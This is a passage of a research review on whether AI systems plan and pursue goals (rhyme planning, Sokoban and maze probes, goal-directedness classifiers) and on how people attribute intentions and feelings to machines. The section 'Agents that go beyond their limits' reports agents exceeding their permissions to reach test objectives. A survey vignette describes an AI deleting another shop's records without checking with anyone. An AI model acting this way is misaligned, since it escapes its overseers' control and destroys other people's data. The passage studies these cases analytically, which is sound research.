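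With couplets, they weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words before the new rhyme did little to make it more likely. With the features still altered, a model reached the new rhyme just as often from its original line as from the line it had written after the change.

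The two groups may disagree because their tests differ. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line and the altered features still indicate which rhyme to use when the model picks the last word, so the wording in between can add little. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only that wording could indicate the rhyme. Their test is better at detecting slight preparation, but a result above chance does not show that a model plans whole lines. Hanna and Ameisen also found, in a small minority of couplets, features that prepared for a short phrase such as "in the night". Both sets of results are consistent with planning over a few words.

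### A rhyme that the model stores but does not use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity recorded when the same model processed a line ending in a different sound.

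| Model | Could a probe predict the rhyme from the line break? | Did replacing the activity there change the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Yes, in up to 63% of attempts |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Almost never |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost never |

The 63% figure is uncertain, with a range of 48% to 78%, because it comes from only five pairs of lines, but the contrast with the other two models is clear. Those models had information about the rhyme at the line break but barely used it there. They relied instead on the last word of the first line, and replacing the activity at that word changed the rhyme.

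A person writing a couplet can choose "night" as soon as she has written "fright", or she can start the second line and look back at "fright" when she needs a rhyme. A language model can also use "fright" at that point, because it can draw on what it stored for any earlier token.

This makes experiments that alter the last word of the first line harder to interpret. The alteration may change a plan, or only the model's record of what it has just read, such as replacing "fright" with "pain". An effect at the line break is better evidence of a plan because the line break has no sound of its own to record. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model they tested by intervening at the last word, but intervening at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

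The experiments on planning rhymes are evidence that a simulator can plan while it writes, but they don't show that it has an aim of its own. The target comes from the couplet, and a base model would stop rhyming if the text turned into a recipe.

### Plans in networks that play games

A language model may imitate the planning in the human text it learns from, but a network that learns a game only from rewards has no human examples to imitate. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines such a network, which plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves before the end.

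The network is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it neither a separate model of what each action leads to nor a procedure for searching through actions. The researchers used probes to look for concepts useful for planning, watched plans form in the network's activity, and then altered those plans. This changed the network's moves, so the plans were guiding its play.

The plans appeared during training together with the ability to benefit from extra computation. Extra time lets a search examine more possibilities but doesn't help a lookup table. The network's method resembled a search that works forwards from the present position and backwards from the goal at the same time. On the earlier road map, such a search would explore from both home and the station until the two paths met.

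Ma and Rui cite earlier evidence from other games. Work from 2024 by Jenner and colleagues found signs of look-ahead inside a chess-playing network. Networks trained on the moves of the board game Othello were found to represent the state of the board, and researchers could change a network's moves by altering that representation. The representation is not a plan, however, because it describes the present position rather than a future one.

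Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training can produce a network that searches, and the Sokoban result makes this less speculative. It doesn't support their further suggestion that such a network might search for something its training didn't reward, because this network planned how to solve the puzzles, which is what its training rewarded. The Sokoban case also avoids one difficulty with language models, because the network produces its moves without simulating a character. If there is an agent, it is the network or the loop of network and game.

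### Finding the way through a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines a behavioural test with probes. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They compared its moves with the shortest routes found by A\*. The model chose a best move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference.

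Adding a key to the grid did change the model's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

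The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. We would expect this if the model was partly continuing a familiar kind of story in which players collect keys. A system that aimed only to reach the goal square would have no reason to prefer the route with the key. But people who have played many such games might pick up the key too, and we wouldn't conclude that they weren't trying to reach the goal.

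The researchers also used probes to reconstruct the model's own map of the grid from its internal activity. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the best probe identified about 75% of the squares correctly. The map was imprecise, but it usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistaken on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed map. Some of these matches are probably chance, because two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid. The others suggest that the model was heading for the goal but was wrong about where things were.

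Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves together. It got the next move right 66% of the time using activity from just after the reasoning, compared with 25% by guessing. Using activity from before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right about 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by guessing. So the activity contained some information about the route, but most of it concerned the next step or two.

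In the last stage, the researchers altered the network's activity. Changing one layer, at the tokens where the probes had worked, did not affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the map's tokens or just before the model gave its answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about a map is close to showing it a different map. The probes therefore found information that a plan would contain, but the experiment did not show that the model used it as a plan.

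### Classifiers for goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to detect goal-directedness in general, without looking for a particular goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, the 2024 paper by Xu and Rivera, compares different ways of producing a policy. One way is to pick its actions at random. Another is to assign random rewards to every situation and find a policy that earns nearly as much as possible. In a third, only a few situations carry a reward, so a successful policy has to look further ahead. The goal-directedness of a policy is then a ratio such as

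$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{rewards in a few situations})}{P(\pi\mid\text{rewards everywhere})}$$

where *P* is the probability that each method would produce the policy π. A ratio above 1 means that the policy looks more like the product of the method that requires looking ahead.

Xu and Rivera first trained a classifier on 10,000 small artificial problems, each with ten situations and four actions. They solved half the problems and gave the other half random policies. The most useful clue was whether a policy chose actions that left it in the same situation. Policies that pursued rewards did this less often and kept more situations within reach.

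They then applied the idea to Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained copies of it on mathematics problems, scoring some on every token and others on a single random token in each text. A classifier learned to use the copies' internal activity to tell the two kinds apart. It also worked on copies trained with a different set of problems, and it placed copies scored on ten tokens per text between the other two kinds.

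This classifier probably does not detect goal-directedness. All the copies learned to predict the text of mathematical solutions, and none of them acted on anything. They differed in how many tokens the training scored, and the classifier may detect only that difference. The test on new problems shows that the classifier had not just memorised the first set, but the same difference in training was present in both sets.

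Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a probe meant to generalise from examples of systems that supposedly have goals can be no better than the choice of examples. Such a probe would be more convincing if it also classified the Sokoban network, whose plans researchers have confirmed by altering them, as having goals, and classified a network that plays from memory as lacking them.

### Agents that go beyond their limits

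In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that AI agents had exceeded their permissions while pursuing the objective of a test. Such cases are good evidence of goal-directed behaviour, since an agent has to keep pursuing a result and find ways around obstacles to do this. They also happened outside the small, artificial settings of most experiments.

These actions are weaker evidence of an intention in Bratman's sense, because a system could produce the same series by choosing afresh at every step, based on a task description that the surrounding program kept supplying. Going beyond a limit is also ambiguous, because the agent may have decided to ignore the limit or may have failed to notice it. Ward and colleagues' test of intention would help. Researchers could rerun the task with the objective already achieved, and if the agent then stayed within its limits, it had probably crossed them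 for the sake of the objective.

These cases also don't show whether the agent is conscious. A phone that recalculates a route can plan around obstacles too, and few people think it experiences anything. Harder obstacles require better predictions and a longer search, but nothing in the reports implies that either must involve experience. Someone who already believes that only conscious beings can pursue goals could treat the cases as evidence of consciousness, but that belief needs separate support.

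The reports also leave open what pursued the objective. People wrote it, a program kept the agent running, and a language model chose the actions, perhaps as it would for a character who will do anything to succeed. The combined system clearly pursued a goal, but that doesn't establish whether the network would pursue anything similar without the test.

### Apparent goals and stored goals

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes distinguishing systems that only appear to have goals from systems with a mechanism that stores information about a goal and keeps it stable. It applies this distinction to systems ranging from simple physical ones to organisms and language models, and recommends testing it by intervention. Presumably, an experimenter would alter the part thought to store the goal to see whether the system pursues a different result, then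 disturb that part to see whether the system restores it.

A thermostat passes the first half of this test because turning its dial moves the room towards a new temperature, but it fails the second half because nothing turns the dial back. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a similar result when writing couplets. Inserting "green" redirected the line, so the model stored a target, if only for the length of a line. But "green" usually didn't rhyme, and a system that firmly held the aim of rhyming would have rejected it. The model wrote towards "green" in most cases, so it did little to protect its aim of rhyming.

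The block-building tests cannot show whether the model stores a goal, because the goal stays in the prompt throughout. An experimenter could delete the goal halfway through and see whether the model kept measuring blocks. In the maze, a probe could identify the goal square from the model's activity, but altering a single layer had no effect. Either the model stores the goal across many layers or the probe found a copy that the model doesn't use.

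Different kinds of experiment have found that goal pursuit in language models is partial. Models use only some of their abilities when pursuing a goal, and they plan ahead for only some of their rhymes. Planning for rhymes generally increases with model size, whereas Everitt and colleagues found that a model's abilities were a poor guide to how fully it used them. These findings are compatible, because a model can plan a line of verse well and still fail to measure a block a second time.

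Each method also has its own typical error. Behavioural tests can miss a system's goal if the system pursues it using a wrong map, and probes can detect a goal or a rhyme that the system does not use. Intervention avoids both errors, but a strong enough intervention may produce behaviour that the network would never produce by itself. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features for a new rhyme by seven, and found that some of their other results depended on how strongly they altered the model. The evidence is best when an intervention uses activity at its natural strength, as Ma and Rui's did, and when a probe and the model's ordinary behaviour indicate the same goal.

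None of these studies altered a stored goal while the same model wrote for characters with opposed aims, such as the player and the guard in the text adventure. If changing one stored state redirected only the player, the goal would belong to that character. If it changed the outcome the model steered towards when writing for either character, that would be some reason to attribute the goal to the network.

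## How people attribute goals and feelings

People usually rely on what a chatbot or robot arm says and does, rather than the activity inside its network, to judge whether it wants something. Philosophers who disagree about whether agency requires consciousness often appeal to the ordinary meaning of words such as "want" and "intend", so it matters how people use these words. If most people refused to attribute intentions to anything they thought had no feelings, a definition of agency that doesn't require consciousness would change the ordinary concept.

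### Shapes that chase and hide

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes. They asked 34 women undergraduates to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The others described living things, usually people, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical one, two men fight over a woman, who hides indoors and then escapes with the smaller man.

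Heider and Simmel told another 36 students to treat the shapes as people and asked questions about them. Of these students, 33 said the disc entered the house for protection or out of fear, and 34 said the large triangle broke the house because it was angry that the others had escaped. The instructions and questions account for some of this agreement. For example, the question "Why did the two triangles fight?" presupposes that they fought.

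The viewers attributed aims and feelings together, saying that the disc hid out of fear and the triangle smashed the walls out of rage. But they presumably knew that the shapes couldn't feel anything, and were describing them as characters, as a reader might describe Hamlet. They also attributed the aims to the triangle and not to the film, just as janus would distinguish a simulated character from its simulator.

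### Two kinds of mental capacity

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 online surveys from 2,040 people. In each survey, people compared 13 characters two at a time. Most surveys were about one of 18 mental capacities, such as whether a five-year-old girl or a chimpanzee was more able to feel pain. The researchers found two groups of capacities whose ratings rose and fell together. They named these "experience", which included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness, and "agency", which included self-control, memory, planning and thought.

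| Character | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Adult human | High | High |
| Infant | High | Low |
| Family dog | High | Low |
| Sociable robot | Low | Moderate |
| God | Low | High |

Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) gives the infant's position, and *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) gives those of the dog and the robot. Agency and experience were also linked to different moral judgements. How much a character would deserve punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience.

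People's ratings of God and the robot suggest that they can think of something as planning without feeling much. However, the researchers chose the label "agency" and did not ask respondents whether anything was an agent. The 18 capacities did not include intending, and desire turned out to belong with experience. A being with only the "agency" capacities would therefore lack the desires that the standard theory of action requires.

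The two dimensions are also less independent than they appear in the table. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings and agency for 8%, so characters rated higher on one capacity were mostly rated higher on the others. And because respondents only compared characters, someone who rated the robot less able to feel pain than a frog may still have thought the robot could feel some. Weisman and colleagues later argued for three dimensions (body, heart and mind) instead of two.

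Newer machines get similar ratings to the 2007 robot. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 AIs and 12 other things, and scored the AIs low to moderate on agency and low on experience. They rated the AIs higher on moral agency, meaning that their actions can be right or wrong, than on the capacity to think and plan. People may therefore hold something responsible for its actions without thinking it has much of a mind.

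### What a company can intend and feel

Some philosophers count companies as agents without feelings, and people often say what a company wants, so companies allow a more direct test. In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz reported that people attribute intentions to a company but not feelings. They asked people to rate ten sentences about an "Acme Corporation" from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, by Sytsma and Machery, reprints the average ratings, which were between 5.2 and 6.6 for sentences in which Acme believed, intended, wanted, knew or decided something. Sentences in which it felt joy or pain, for example, or imagined a purple square, averaged between 2.1 and 4.7.

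Sytsma and Machery got similar results when they gave the sentences to 51 students in Pittsburgh. "Acme Corporation intends to release a new product this January" averaged 6.5, and "Acme Corporation is feeling excruciating pain" averaged 1.6. Other researchers found the same pattern in Hong Kong, though people there distinguished less sharply between groups and individuals than Americans did.

Knobe and Prinz inferred that ordinary people have a concept of consciousness and withhold it from companies because of what companies are made of. Sytsma and Machery had a simpler explanation, that a company can't smile, laugh or do the other things that normally show joy. They asked 22 more students to rate sentences about behaviour. "Acme Corporation is building a new factory" averaged 6.7 and "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" averaged 1.2. If saying that a company feels joy sounds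 odd for the same reason as saying that it eats a burrito, the ratings are not evidence about how people think of consciousness.

Knobe and Prinz had also compared sentences about the same state with and without the word "feeling". "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" sounded natural, while "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" sounded odd. But only the first sentence says what the regret is about. Sytsma and Machery moved that detail to the other sentence, and in a further test left it out of both:

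| State | Who tested it | Which version had the extra detail | With "feeling" | Without "feeling" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Knobe and Prinz | Without "feeling" | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| Upset | Knobe and Prinz | Without "feeling" | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Regret | Sytsma and Machery | With "feeling" | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Upset | Sytsma and Machery | With "feeling" | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Depressed | Sytsma and Machery | Neither | 4.0 | 4.1 |

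The small reversals in the third and fourth rows could be due to chance, and "Acme Corporation regrets" sounds incomplete as a sentence. The last row is the cleanest comparison: 48 students read about a stockbroker who explains that a company is "depressed" when its departments stop their projects to reflect on their mistakes, and adding "feeling" made no difference.

Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, varied the word "feeling" and the added detail separately, using sentences such as "McDonalds is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling". The detail made sentences about groups sound more natural, but not sentences about individuals, and "feeling" had no significant effect. These results are good evidence against Knobe and Prinz's second test, but weaker evidence that people treat all mental states alike, because several of the sentences without the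 word "feeling" still describe a feeling, such as a battalion "in excruciating pain". The original gap between intending to release a product and being in pain remains, but its explanation is uncertain.

Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013) argue in *Thinking things and feeling things* that people generally take sentences attributing mental states to a group to be about its members. On that reading, "the sorority is feeling some regret" means that the women in it regret something. If "Acme intends to release a new product" likewise means that its managers intend to, then people who accept the sentence are attributing an intention only to conscious humans.

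According to Knobe, later researchers compared what people say about God with what they say about Google and found exactly the same pattern. The comparison is useful because God has no members, so Phelan and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover God. Sytsma and Machery's might, since many people think of God as having no body to smile or weep with.

People do, however, attribute feelings to some individual objects. Knobe and Prinz described a chair that a sorceress had given a mind, so that it thought, planned and complained when people ignored its requests. When they asked people whether it could feel happy or sad, the average answer was 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for Acme. *The analytic functionalists were probably right* likewise reports that people will attribute feelings to robots if the description brings to mind the role those feelings play.

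Arico proposes that when something strikes people as an agent, they are disposed to attribute consciousness to it as well. This fits Heider and Simmel's viewers, who saw both pursuit and rage in a triangle. If Arico is right, people ordinarily link agency and consciousness by habit. This link is weaker than a requirement, because people can resist the habit when they have a reason to, as they apparently do with God.

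### Chatbots and other AI systems

Colombatto and Fleming (2024) conducted the best-known study of what people attribute to language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that most people in their representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and that frequent users attributed more. TweakTown's *Most people believe AIs like ChatGPT have some kind of 'consciousness'* puts the share at two-thirds of 300 respondents.

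Most people can think a chatbot might be conscious even if few believe that it is. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems already had subjective experience, defined much as this report defines consciousness. The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. These low figures can be reconciled with the finding above, because at least half the public gave a figure of 5% or more, and someone who thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance may well attribute "some degree" of experience when a scale allows it.

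People are divided on whether AI assistants have intentions. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports a September 2025 poll of 353 US adults, in which 37% said that their main AI assistant probably or definitely had intentions, 47% said that it did not, and 16% were unsure, with a margin of error of 6.8 points. The 37% is a share of people, while Dreksler and colleagues' 5% is a probability, so comparing them doesn't show that people find intentions much easier to attribute than feelings.

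In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a study of legal blame that ended by asking 199 US participants to rate the AI systems they used on four scales from 0 to 100. Two scales covered agency, including how far the systems could "make plans and work towards goals", and two covered pain and pleasure. On both of the pain and pleasure scales, 66% of participants gave the lowest possible rating. The published averages and correlations don't show how many participants gave the maximum for planning and zero for pain, which would clearly separate the two.

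Earlier in the study, participants had divided the fault for accidents involving AI. In one case, an AI system asked to fix a restaurant's slow website deleted another shop's records to free up space. Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 36% assigned some fault to the AI itself in at least one. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first". The share of fault people assigned was at most weakly related to their ratings of AI's agency (a correlation of 0.12) or experience (0.11), so blame is a poor guide to whether someone thinks a machine has goals or feelings, even though blaming a system looks like treating it as an agent. Gray and colleagues found a much higher correlation between agency and punishment, but they compared different characters rather than different people's views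 of AI, so the two results are compatible.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether an AI could match human performance at various tasks without subjective experience. Most of the public thought that it would need experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task for which most of the researchers thought this. This question is the closest any of these surveys comes to asking whether sophisticated action requires consciousness. The public's answer may reflect the particular jobs, since a therapist, unlike a route planner, has to understand feelings.

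### Questions, figures of speech and facts

People readily describe things as planning or intending while denying that they feel pain, which suggests that their idea of having a goal doesn't include feeling. It is less clear whether their idea of an agent includes consciousness. Researchers could test this directly by asking people whether a machine that certainly experiences nothing could still intend to do something, then asking the same about a conscious machine that behaves identically. Sytsma and Machery recommend a similar method, comparing a person with a simple robot doing the same task, so that differences in behaviour can't explain the answers. They concede that people may still imagine the person as able to do more.

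Without such a test, a "no" to Verasight's question is ambiguous. One respondent may think that an assistant has no plans at all. Another may think that it plans well but doesn't "really" intend anything because it isn't conscious, which treats consciousness as part of intention. "Your main AI assistant" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the network, the product or the character who answers. Someone could say that the character has intentions much as Heider and Simmel's viewers said that the triangle wanted to catch the disc.

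A driver who says her phone wants her to turn left would probably deny, if asked, that it wants anything. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that people consistently attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems even while acknowledging that the systems lack them, most reliably when the systems use language and respond to what people say. Because people may not mean such talk literally, it doesn't show that they have a concept of an agent that feels nothing.

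Even sincere and unambiguous answers would be evidence about people's ideas rather than about machines. *AI models as consciousness attributors* separates whether a system is conscious from what leads people to think it is. It describes an earlier survey in which a language model's reflections on itself and expressions of emotion made it seem conscious more than its apparent knowledge did, though the same cue made some respondents more inclined to see consciousness and others less. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of a phrase that strengthens the impression. A developer could train a chatbot to use that phrase more or less often, changing how conscious it seems to many users, without improving its planning or giving it any experience it lacked before.
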